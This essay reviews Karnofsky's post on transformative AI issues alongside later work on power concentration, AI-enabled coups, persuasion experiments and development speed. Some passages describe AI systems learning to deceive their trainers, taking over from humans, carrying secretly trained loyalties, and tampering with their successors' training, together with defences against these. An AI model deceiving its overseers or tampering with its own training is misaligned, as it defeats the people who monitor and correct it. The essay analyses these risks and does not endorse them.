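# Karnofsky's "Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)": its claims and what became of them

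## What the post asks and which issues it lists

*Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* surveys the problems that very powerful AI could raise for society. Holden Karnofsky published it on his blog, Cold Takes, and the podcast directory Chartable dates the audio version 5 January 2023. According to Harvard's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and then Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk since 2015. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI* that he joined the company in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out protocols for managing the risks of powerful models.

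In his 2021 series "Most Important Century", Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could make this century the most important in human history. Between 29 November and 22 December 2022, he published four pieces on the danger of misaligned AI and how to avoid it. Misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and in the worst case takes control from humans. Two weeks later, in this post, he asked what else could determine whether the arrival of advanced AI goes well or badly.

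### The feedback loop

Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That definition sets no measurable threshold, and most of his argument relies on a narrower idea from *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is one AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

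PASTA matters because of a feedback loop that Karnofsky takes from standard models of economic growth. For most of history, he argues, more resources fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. In his example, eight people with eight units of food have eight ideas, each of which multiplies the food supply by 1.5. That gives 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units of food, enough for 205 people with 205 ideas. The loop stopped a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. AI could restart it, because extra resources would buy more AI systems, which would have more ideas, which would produce more resources.

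In the growth models, productivity becomes infinite in a finite time once innovation is fully automated. In a simple version, the percentage growth rate of output Y is proportional to Y, so dY/dt = kY², and the solution Y₀/(1 − kY₀t) becomes infinite at t = 1/(kY₀). Exponential growth, by contrast, stays finite at every time t. Real growth would hit physical limits first, so the useful prediction is a steep acceleration, which Karnofsky puts at perhaps hundreds of years of progress in a few months.

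William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse later made a more modest version of the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid AI progress that follows once AI systems do most AI research. They think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, but that progress in AI could stall. If it did, most of what follows would no longer be urgent.

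### The test and the six issues

Karnofsky begins by describing a view he rejects, which is that AI will mainly speed up science and technology, so people will do the good and bad things they were going to do anyway, but sooner. On this view, no one needs to prepare for anything in particular beyond the ordinary work of improving the future, and risks that are hard to foresee will be easier to handle when they arrive.

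The problem with this view is that AI would not speed everything up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if every historical process ran ten times faster, the same events would simply happen sooner. With AI, however, human thought, learning and negotiation would lag behind, as would institutions with fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In his guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes, Karnofsky doubts that society can count on "adapting as we go".

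He still calls the rejected view a good starting point, since it discourages people from listing every strange thing that technology might bring. Under his own test, an issue qualifies if how people handle the development of transformative AI could durably and dramatically change the future, and if doing the right things ahead of time could make a large, lasting difference. Even an enormous problem fails this test if people could deal with it just as well once it arrived.

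Karnofsky lists six candidates:

- Misaligned AI: AI systems could end up with goals of their own and displace humans as the species that determines what happens.
- Power imbalances: the countries or coalitions that lead on AI could become far more powerful than the rest, though there are also dangers in powerful AI spreading too widely.
- Early applications of AI: what people use advanced AI for first could affect how things go in the long run.
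- New life forms: ethics and law may need rethinking for AI systems and for digital people, simulated persons who react as a human would and whom others could copy, speed up and edit.
- Persistent policies and norms: some laws and attitudes may survive rapid technological change, which makes it worth improving them beforehand.
- Speed of development: society may adapt badly to very rapid advances, in which case limiting their pace would help.

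Societal epistemics, or how well a society forms true and considered beliefs, appears only as an example under early applications, where Karnofsky hopes that people will use early AI more for education and truth-seeking than for manipulative persuasion. He expects the list to be incomplete. He ranks misaligned AI first, partly because he finds it hard to name goals he could be confident in for most of the other areas.

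He also doubted that everything on the list met the second condition. If AI causes lasting unemployment, for instance, a universal basic income might help, but he saw no clear reason why governments would find it easier to introduce one now than after the unemployment began.

### Could aligned AI solve the rest?

Early action may also not be worth much for a more general reason. If superintelligent AI, meaning AI far smarter than humans, turns out badly misaligned, it takes over and the other five issues stop mattering. If it is aligned and does what its makers intend, people can ask it to solve those five issues. Either way, alignment is the only problem that needs work today.

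Karnofsky accepts the part about misalignment, writing that the other issues "seem irrelevant if this happens", but he does not discuss leaving them to aligned AI. Even the part he accepts is open to dispute. In January 2024 the researcher Lukas Finnveden released *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well*, a series now on the website of the research organisation Forethought. It includes projects for a world in which people neither align AI nor keep it out of positions of power. Developers might still be able to make the dispositions of such systems somewhat better, and Finnveden thinks this is worth studying in advance.

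In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the fullest answer to the idea of leaving everything to aligned AI. They agree that waiting often makes sense. For example, searching by hand for new drug candidates has limited value if AI will soon do it far faster, because the early effort matters only until the AI arrives. They also see little to gain from preparing now for nanotechnology or technology for reshaping human preferences, since both will probably come late, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in them.

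Some problems, though, arise before the AI that could solve them. AI may be able to distort public reasoning before anyone can use it to govern such systems competently. A small group might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company, and then control the superintelligence that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger earlier than an AI takeover, since a takeover is easier when the AI systems are helping willing humans who already hold some power. The power grab is their strongest case, because once it succeeded, nobody else could use superintelligence to restore the balance of power, which is the remedy the objection relies on.

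Early work can also postpone a problem until AI can help solve it. For example, an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least without wide approval, would give people time to consult superintelligent advisers about how to govern space before anyone claims it.

Other problems arise late but can only be solved early, partly because early decisions set precedents. The norms that governments are now settling on autonomous weapons could affect how far states build drone armies later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and note that the last significant one has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. That is weaker evidence than it seems that new agreements would last, because for most of those years nobody could make money by mining an asteroid, so nobody had the incentive to break the treaty that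 an intelligence explosion would create.

Time lags are another reason. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not shorten that by much. People who will make major decisions need time to learn the background. Politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so whoever is in office when superintelligence arrives may be hard to replace in time.

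Rivals will sign some agreements only while neither knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China each promising that, if it reaches superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each side should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of all of them, but once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share. Similarly, almost everyone within a country might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, but the people who stand to gain such control will resist limits once they know who they are.

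The arithmetic depends on what the parties want. If u(x) is the value a party places on a share x of the world's resources, and u(0) is zero, a guaranteed fifth is better than a 20% chance of everything when u(0.2) is greater than 0.2 × u(1). This is true if each additional share is worth less than the one before. A government that valued supremacy for its own sake would refuse the deal, and one that thought it was 90% likely to win would demand much more than a fifth.

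Enforcing such deals is harder still. When Karnofsky raised the idea in 2023, he wrote that he did not know whether anyone could enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making the promises credible is very challenging and suggest that AI could help. But if a deal needs AI tools to verify it, the two sides can sign only after the tools exist and before a winner emerges, and that interval could be short or nonexistent.

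The rest of their reply concerns problems that superintelligence will be able to solve. People can still change when its help arrives, what form it takes and who receives it. Collecting good data in a field, or framing its questions well, could make AI useful there a few months sooner, which would be a long time during an intelligence explosion. Governments could loosen the procurement and data rules that keep officials from using the best models. Developers could decide now whether an AI adviser should flatter a politician and serve narrow self-interest, or refuse and encourage reflection. If only a few company leaders or officials have superintelligent advice, everyone else may struggle to hold them to account.

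How far this reply succeeds depends on two unknowns. The first is how much time will pass between AI that causes these problems and AI that can solve them. A gap of a few months would leave less time for things to go wrong, but almost no time for a treaty negotiation that starts late. The second is whether early work will last. Karnofsky feared that it would be very hard to design policies today that reliably make things better in a radically changed world. This worry applies most to detailed rules for space or digital minds, and less to simple measures against a power grab, which need to hold only through the dangerous period.

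### Two later lists

Both later works cover much of the same ground as Karnofsky's overview but use different criteria for what to include. Finnveden collected projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI came within about ten years and that were not primarily about controlling or aligning it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list "grand challenges", which they define as developments where decisions about how to handle them change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. They measure that percentage on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome. Nobody can measure such a quantity, but the threshold is clearly low. They say that a technology that might let a totalitarian regime permanently seize 1% of all resources could count, though Karnofsky probably would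 not have called that outcome dramatic. The definition also leaves out his condition that early action must help, which they discuss separately in their reply to the objection.

| | Karnofsky | Finnveden | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for inclusion | Durable, dramatic difference; early action helps | Especially valuable if transformative AI is near; not mainly about alignment or control | Handling changes the future's expected value by at least 0.1% |
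| Loss of control to AI | Misaligned AI | Backup plans for misaligned AI only | AI takeover |
| Power and destructive technology | Power imbalances | Governance during explosive growth | Power-concentrating mechanisms; highly destructive technologies |
| Beliefs and reasoning | An example under early applications | Epistemics | Epistemic disruption |
| Digital minds | New life forms | Sentience and rights of digital minds | AI agents and digital minds |
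| Lasting values and rules | Persistent policies and norms | No separate category | Value lock-in mechanisms |
| Pace of change | Speed of development | Governance during explosive growth | A possible response, not a challenge |
| Competition and cooperation | Mentioned in an appendix | Cooperative AI | New competitive pressures |
| Other | None | None | Space governance; abundance; unknown unknowns |

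The rows match only loosely. For example, Karnofsky's early applications cover any use of AI that comes before a general acceleration of science, while the two later lists narrow this topic to beliefs and reasoning. The later lists also add topics he left out, the largest of which is space governance.

The overlap does not show that Karnofsky's post influenced either list. In one forum version of his acknowledgements, Finnveden thanks Karnofsky, among others, for general comments and discussion, which shows only that the two were in contact. The version on Forethought's site omits Karnofsky's name. Finnveden adds that few of the ideas were original to him. He also thanks Carl Shulman, whose work on digital minds with the philosopher Nick Bostrom Karnofsky had recommended to his readers. Shared conversations could explain much of the resemblance. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Karnofsky once,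 for a 2024 paper on commitments that AI companies can make in advance, and do not cite the post.

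## Power imbalances, and why misalignment was ranked above them

Power imbalances came closest to misaligned AI in Karnofsky's 2023 ranking, and by July 2025 he thought the two were of roughly similar importance. His argument on Cold Takes for taking them seriously has three premises:

1. AI compresses many years of scientific and technological progress into a short time.
2. Whoever is slightly ahead when this happens will therefore have technology far ahead of everyone else's.
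3. Technology that far ahead lets its owner dominate the rest.

As a possible precedent, he mentions the few smallish European states that once took over much of the rest of the world.

### How a short lead becomes a long one

The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up progress. If 100 years of progress fit into six months, technology advances 200 times as fast as usual, and a three-month lead equals 50 years of normal progress, roughly the time from the biplanes of 1918 to the Moon landing. At a century per decade, the minimum pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the same lead equals two and a half years, which would mostly give an army better versions of the weapons its rivals already have.

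Accelerating growth can also widen a lead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy model in which an economy's output at time t is e^(t²). If one country is one unit of time ahead of another on this curve, the ratio of their outputs is e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1). This ratio is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2, even though neither country manages its economy better than the other. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the ratio would stay at about 2.7.

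However, the head start in this example is large, since the leader's economy is already 2.7 times the size of its rival's at t = 0. With a head start of 0.1, the leader is 1% ahead at t = 0, 23% ahead at t = 1 and 51% ahead at t = 2. The gap still grows, but takes much longer to become overwhelming.

It is less certain that a technological lead would bring dominance. Power stations and high-tech factories now take about one to three years to build, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, and even Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built unusually fast, took ten months. A country three months ahead might therefore design new weapons but be unable to manufacture them before its rival had designed them too. Cyberattacks need no new factories, though, and robots could shorten construction. The leader might also secure things that rivals could not easily take back, such as scarce minerals or sites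 for solar farms on the high seas and in space. All this assumes that rivals cannot steal the leader's work.

Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle, since a country facing conquest could threaten to use them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that this threat would be enough. He suggests that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Surveillance and propaganda might also let one country take over another without any clear moment when a nuclear response made sense. He admits that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

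Karnofsky also worried about the opposite problem, that powerful AI might spread too widely. He cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which imagines a future where do-it-yourself biology tools let anybody with basic training kill millions. Measures against one danger can worsen the other. Releasing a powerful model to everyone makes it harder for one group to gain a decisive advantage, but also gives the model to terrorists. Surveillance that could catch terrorists would also help a dictator find dissidents. MacAskill and Moorhouse would like many people to have superintelligent advice without access to particularly dangerous knowledge, such as how to design bioweapons. A company can withhold that knowledge more easily when it runs the model itself than when anyone can download and retrain it.

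### Deals before anyone has won

One remedy in Karnofsky's post is for evenly matched countries or coalitions to agree in advance to share resources and territory. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them.

In a simple model, two sides have less room for a bargain as the winner becomes clearer, and none once the winner is certain. Each side values a share x of the world's resources at √x, so a side that expects to win everything with probability p will accept any guaranteed share above p². At even odds, each side needs at least 25%, which leaves half of everything to bargain over. If one side is 90% likely to win, it needs 81% and its rival needs 1%, which leaves 18%.

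A deal would be hard to enforce, because the argument for making one assumes that the winner will be strong enough to ignore everyone else. In the same model, the winner gets a value of 1 by keeping everything and about 0.71 by handing over half. Both sides can foresee this, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the two sides could build their automated armies to obey the treaty, or that third-party "treaty bots" could enforce it. Either way, each side would have to verify how powerful AI systems would behave, and nobody yet has a reliable method for that. This remedy may therefore require progress on alignment.

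### Helping the right side to lead

The other remedy is to help a particular country or company develop powerful AI first. Karnofsky called this "competition", in contrast to "caution", which means avoiding a disaster that harms everyone. He thought that who led was enormously important, but had big reservations about the usual ways of acting on that belief.

Karnofsky argued that people get more excited about helping the good guys win than about preventing sloppy engineering, and that they are too sure who the good guys are. He had seen two companies each justify their work by the need to beat the other. He added that it is hard to predict from people's present behaviour what they would do with enormous power. The one test he suggested was to put more trust in people and companies willing to hurt their own chances of leading in order to reduce the risk for everyone. He compared this to the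 judgment of Solomon, in which the true mother gives up her baby to save its life.

Countries are easier to judge, and Karnofsky thought it arguably clear that non-authoritarian ones would be better leaders. But he feared that persuading US policymakers of AI's importance would lead to a government project that raced ahead with little caution. Other governments might respond with their own projects, and some could raise public money faster. The United States might therefore have a better chance of leading if most AI research stayed in private companies.

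Amodei argues for competition with fewer reservations. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat, wants an end to sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, and thinks democracies must outmatch autocracies militarily. But he ranks democracies as the next threat, because AI tools take so few people to operate that a government could get around the usual safeguards. He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He also thinks a balance of power between countries would not be enough, since each government could still use AI to repress its own people.

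A strong lead could also make caution easier. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country far enough ahead could slow down during the period of fastest change without being overtaken. Whether it would do so depends on its leaders. Karnofsky expected US policymakers to focus on competition unless more of them saw the need for caution.

### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky now works for Anthropic, one of the competitors. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, he said Anthropic should care a lot about winning the race. He argued that a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways outsiders cannot, for example by developing cheap safety measures that its rivals might adopt. He also did not think they would slow down if Anthropic dropped out.

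Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder and Dario Amodei's sister. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake in the company at tens or conceivably hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern about bias legitimate. He said he had never cared about money, but people should weigh his arguments and incentives instead of trusting him. He also said nobody would see him as neutral even if he worked for a nonprofit, so he gave up little by joining the company. Wiblin replied that outsiders often lack the information they would need to judge such arguments.

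Karnofsky's test of trustworthiness became relevant to his employer, Anthropic, in 2026. On 24 February, the company released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose development Karnofsky had led. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Anthropic argued that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not. It also said that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that its models had reached dangerous capability levels, because that could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

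The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky had advocated the change but had not been at the company when it made the commitments. A commenter on Karnofsky's post about the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), questioned his consistency because he had earlier written a report on "if-then commitments" for reducing AI risk.

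A promise to stop, even if it means falling behind, is close to the evidence of good character that Karnofsky asked for in 2023. Without such a promise, outsiders have one less way to distinguish Anthropic from rivals that also say they must win for everyone's sake. But if those rivals would never slow down, Anthropic might have lost its position by keeping the promise, without making anyone much safer.

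### The 2023 ranking

Karnofsky gave three main reasons for putting misaligned AI first. He thought misalignment was likely by default, because developers train AI by trial and error and will sometimes reward the wrong behaviour. For example, trainers who are mistaken about a question will reward wrong answers, and so may teach an AI system to deceive them. He also thought people could prevent misalignment, and would be more likely to do so as more of them understood the risk. Finally, he thought the risk was underrated compared with the simpler hope that people one likes will develop powerful AI first.

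The other issues ranked lower largely because Karnofsky was unsure what to aim for. He was confident that it would be bad for AI systems to defeat humanity, but much less confident that anyone could say today which digital beings should have rights, or which uses of AI should come first, and still agree with the answer later. His only confident claim about power was that good decision-makers should make the key decisions, and he did not know how to identify such decision-makers.

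This reason for ranking power imbalances lower applies to deciding who should lead. It is a much weaker objection to efforts to stop anyone from seizing complete control, because a person can support those efforts without knowing who would make good decisions.

### Would a future without catastrophe be good?

In an appendix, Karnofsky defends another premise behind his priorities, that the future will probably be good if people avoid catastrophe. He sets aside AI's special role and considers a future that would have come anyway but arrives sooner.

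Karnofsky is optimistic partly because human life became healthier, less poor and less violent over the last couple of hundred years, although he notes that animals did not benefit. He suggests that most people would like to be kind and fair if it took little sacrifice, and that it takes less as societies grow richer. With advanced enough technology, a kind of utopia might be cheap to provide.

He is also concerned that a single person or small group might come to rule the world, and that the ruler could be "a crazy or horrible person". Another concern is that competition might favour organisations that put everything into acquiring more resources, perhaps with a workforce of digital people who never take a break. He guesses that average quality of life is more likely to improve than to get worse, though he is very far from confident. Because dictatorship is one of his reasons for doubt,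 that guess gives only limited support for ranking power imbalances below misalignment.

MacAskill challenged the focus on avoiding catastrophe in his 2025 series "Better Futures". In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, he defines Surviving (S) as the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is S multiplied by F.

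MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are 80% for S and 10% for F, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Raising S to 100% would increase this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Raising F to 100% would increase it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

Nobody expects to solve either problem completely, and the advantage of raising F is smaller for modest improvements, where one extra percentage point of F is worth eight times as much as one extra point of S. The result also depends heavily on the guess that F is only 10%. If F were 50%, raising it to 100% would be worth four times as much as guaranteeing survival, rather than 36 times.

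Karnofsky also compares the future with life today, while MacAskill compares it with the best possible future. Both could be right, since a wonderful future might still be only a tenth as good as the best one. Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, acknowledges in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* (2026) that a future worth a minute fraction of the best need not be barren or hollow. Someone who mainly wants to secure a good future could therefore accept MacAskill's figures and still prioritize preventing catastrophe.

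MacAskill claims only that Flourishing is comparable in priority to Surviving, not that it should come first. His main doubt is whether people today can do much about it. One promising area he lists is reducing the risk that a few people gain too much power.

### AI-enabled coups and the revised ranking

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined that risk in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who seize or hold power by force have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and any of them might refuse or expose the plot. AI that can do the helpers' work would remove this check.

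The report describes three main ways this could happen. Leaders could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, such as an automated army that obeys even illegal orders from the president. Someone could secretly train a loyalty to themselves into AI systems that the government and armed forces later adopt. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it to develop weapons, plan strategy or carry out cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

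Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours about similar dangers, and his two main scenarios were a reckless head of state and secret loyalties. He said a ruler might stay in control permanently by creating digital versions of himself to supervise everyone. He guessed that a human takeover was less likely than an AI takeover, though perhaps not by much. He thought the human one would probably be at least as bad, because humans seem more likely to be vindictive or to want others to suffer.

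He judged the two risks to be "in the ballpark of each other", with misalignment probably still the bigger one, and said that the community around him had focused a little too much on misalignment. He described this as an intuitive guess, but it was a clear change from 2023, when he feared that people generally overrated power imbalances compared with misaligned AI.

The two risks are also connected. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup attempt would make an AI takeover much easier, since the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. Some defences work against both. Karnofsky suggests that AI companies keep exhaustive records of how they train a model, have a second person check any further training, and prevent even the chief executive from secretly changing the model's loyalties. The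 same controls would make it harder for a misaligned AI to tamper with the training of its successors, and he considers such tampering one of the main things to watch for.

Deciding how AI itself should respond to a plot is harder. A system that reports its users will sometimes accuse innocent people, and Karnofsky thinks training AI to sabotage its users would be disastrous. He suggests starting with AI that refuses to break the law. That would not stop a government that changed the law first, and MacAskill and Moorhouse would like AI to refuse to help with extreme bids for power even when legal.

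Amodei includes AI companies among the possible culprits, because they control large data centres, know the most about using their models and can influence huge numbers of people. He suggests that they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. A company could later withdraw such a promise, as Anthropic's new safety policy showed. The promise would be more reliable if it were part of the company's formal governance, an option Amodei also raises.

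Michael Dickens doubts there is time to solve problems of this kind. In a review of AI safety work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, he set aside AI-enabled coups, digital sentience and several other issues because he saw "no visible path" to solving them before transformative AI arrives. He thinks early work is of little benefit if such AI can help solve a problem, and that the remaining problems are unlikely to be solved in time. He leans toward slowing AI development instead, but says he is quite uncertain and that the decision deserved much more attention than he gave it.

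Besides the reasons for early work in the previous section, a more specific reply for coups is that partial progress would still help. Karnofsky has no plan to bring the risk of a power grab below 1%, but he has many ideas for reducing it and would be happy with a reduction. Keeping a record of who has trained a model does not require anyone to settle what makes a mind conscious. The lack of a complete solution is not enough reason to neglect coups, since Dickens also thinks that researchers are nowhere close to solving alignment, yet he still gives priority to reducing the risk of misaligned AI through policy.

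## Which uses of AI come first, and how fast change comes

People will use AI for narrower purposes before it speeds up science in general, and Karnofsky thought those early uses might have lasting effects. His main example on Cold Takes was that AI might, by default, become a powerful persuasion tool and cause dysfunction throughout society before it brought rapid scientific progress.

The case for steering early AI towards truth-seeking has three premises: the order in which uses of AI arrive is not fixed, people can influence it, and their influence has lasting effects. Karnofsky presented all this only as a possibility, and most of the evidence came later.

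### Whether the order is fixed

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse support the first premise. They point out that AI is not a single technology, and that which projects receive major investment depends a lot on chance and choice. Without intervention, investment may favour persuasion. They estimate that the world spends perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where advertisers can quickly and easily find out whether a message worked.

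But a general-purpose chatbot gains many uses at once. A model that can argue for a false claim can usually argue against one too. A well-known early experiment, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), tested how well a model could argue against false claims, using 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 then argued against it over three rounds of messages. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Follow-up work by the same researchers suggested that the model persuaded people mainly by citing facts.

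The order in which uses of AI come therefore depends more on what people tell a capable model to do than on which ability appears first. This means that people can influence the order, but also that the abilities needed for truth-seeking make manipulation possible.

### The persuasion experiments

Two large studies of political persuasion appeared in December 2025, one in *Science* and one in *Nature*. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models on topics drawn from 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

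The leading models moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 3.6 points more than the message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points, so a model trained with 100 times the compute of the leading ones would gain about 3.2 points on a baseline of 10.6. Training methods could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

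Personalisation made little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it added 0.4 points to a baseline of 8.5. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Unlike the British study, it found no clear benefit from interaction either.

Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), combining all the most effective methods could shift opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed.

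The *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested persuasion on choices that people care about more. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. David Rand, who co-wrote both studies, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements.

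Lin and colleagues also asked participants how they would vote if the election were that day. The chatbots changed the share choosing a given candidate by 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points in the United States, 8.4 to 9.8 in Canada and 6.3 to 9.5 in Poland. These figures overstate what one campaign could achieve, because they compare people who heard arguments for a candidate with people who heard arguments for the rival. The pro-Harris conversations raised her share by 2.1 points from participants' earlier answers, and the pro-Trump ones raised his by 1.4.

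### Strangers and companions

In July 2025, five months before the two studies appeared in journals, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that mass persuasion was an overrated risk. He argued that a million extra persuasion experts would achieve very little, whereas a million extra scientists would greatly speed up a field. Political campaigns already spend huge amounts trying to change votes and find it very hard. He thought studies that found large effects mostly asked people about things they had not thought about, did not care about and would not act on.

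The *Nature* results partly support him. Voting intentions moved least in the American presidential race, where most people had probably made up their minds, while support for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs shifted by double digits. The study recorded intentions, not votes. Nature Asia (2025) also noted that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real campaigns, where people can ignore a chatbot.

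His argument fits the Canadian and Polish results less well, since people care about national elections there too. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. But a campaign also has to get people to talk to its chatbot. If one American voter in twenty had a pro-Harris conversation with it, and her share among those voters rose by 2.1 points, her national share would rise by only about 0.1 points. A chatbot that most voters already used every day could have a much larger effect.

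Karnofsky worries more about AI companions. He argues that people care more about their relationships than their beliefs, and will do violent or absurd things when their friends approve. If 1% or 10% of the population were completely loyal to AI companions, the companions could recruit those people to demand unmonitored data centres, for example. He also fears companions could be "junk food for relationships", satisfying people's immediate wish for company while making them less likely to find a partner.

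Wiblin, the interviewer, doubted that AI companions would be much more compelling than computer games and social media. Karnofsky replied that each addiction can take away a different long-term benefit, and that an addiction to companions might leave people without a family. Neither the studies nor the interview settles the question, because a nine-minute conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot is weak evidence about a relationship that lasts for years.

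Many people may prefer an AI companion that flatters them. This casts doubt on MacAskill and Moorhouse's prediction in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that competition will favour honest AI because users will prefer it, though the prediction is plausible for AI advisers.

### Changing the order, and making the change last

Developers have some control over how their models are used, because training affects how persuasive a model is, but they cannot control other people's models. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or foreign government could do the same without help from a leading AI company, so it may be easier to promote good uses than to prevent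 bad ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build AI tools for better reasoning now, including assistants that check arguments in real time, policy advisers and tutors for politicians. They think AI fact-checkers could build on Community Notes, the system on X that adds context to viral posts and seems to work better than earlier fact-checking on social media.

They also hope for AI forecasters that outperform the best human ones. They say developers could in theory train such a system on data in chronological order, having it predict the events of 2016 from what was known by the end of 2015, then those of 2017, and so on, but concede that this could be difficult. A system with a strong record on questions people can later check might also earn trust on more controversial ones.

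People who disagree about politics can still check a forecaster's record, which gives them a reason to trust the same source. Accurate forecasts are useful to people with very different aims, which partly answers Karnofsky's doubt that anyone could pick the right early uses and still agree with the choice later. However, accurate forecasts could also help people plan a coup. Forecasting records also offer little guidance on moral questions, and politicians may ignore predictions they dislike.

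The third premise, that the effects last, has the least support. The experiments followed people for a month or two and measured individual opinions, so they fall well short of showing a lasting change in how well society forms beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that some harmful falsehoods have survived for centuries, such as the belief that Jews murdered Christians for religious rituals. They also fear that people might become so wary of AI persuasion that they reject sound arguments. But early uses could matter even if their direct effects faded within a few years, provided people made irreversible decisions in that time.

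### Slowing everyone down

The final issue on Karnofsky's list was the speed of development. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger of rapid change with the Cuban missile crisis. Ten times faster, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course.

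In 2023, Karnofsky suggested that agreements or regulations could slow everyone down, since any company or government acting alone has a reason to hurry. Finnveden's series *Project Ideas* (Forethought, 2024) includes a possible limit under which technology and the economy would grow no more than five times as fast as in 2023. Even at that limit, a century of normal progress would take 20 years, and an economy that used to grow by 3% a year could grow by 15%, doubling about every five years. Finnveden adds that countries would need a way to verify that everyone was complying, and that finding one is a big open problem.

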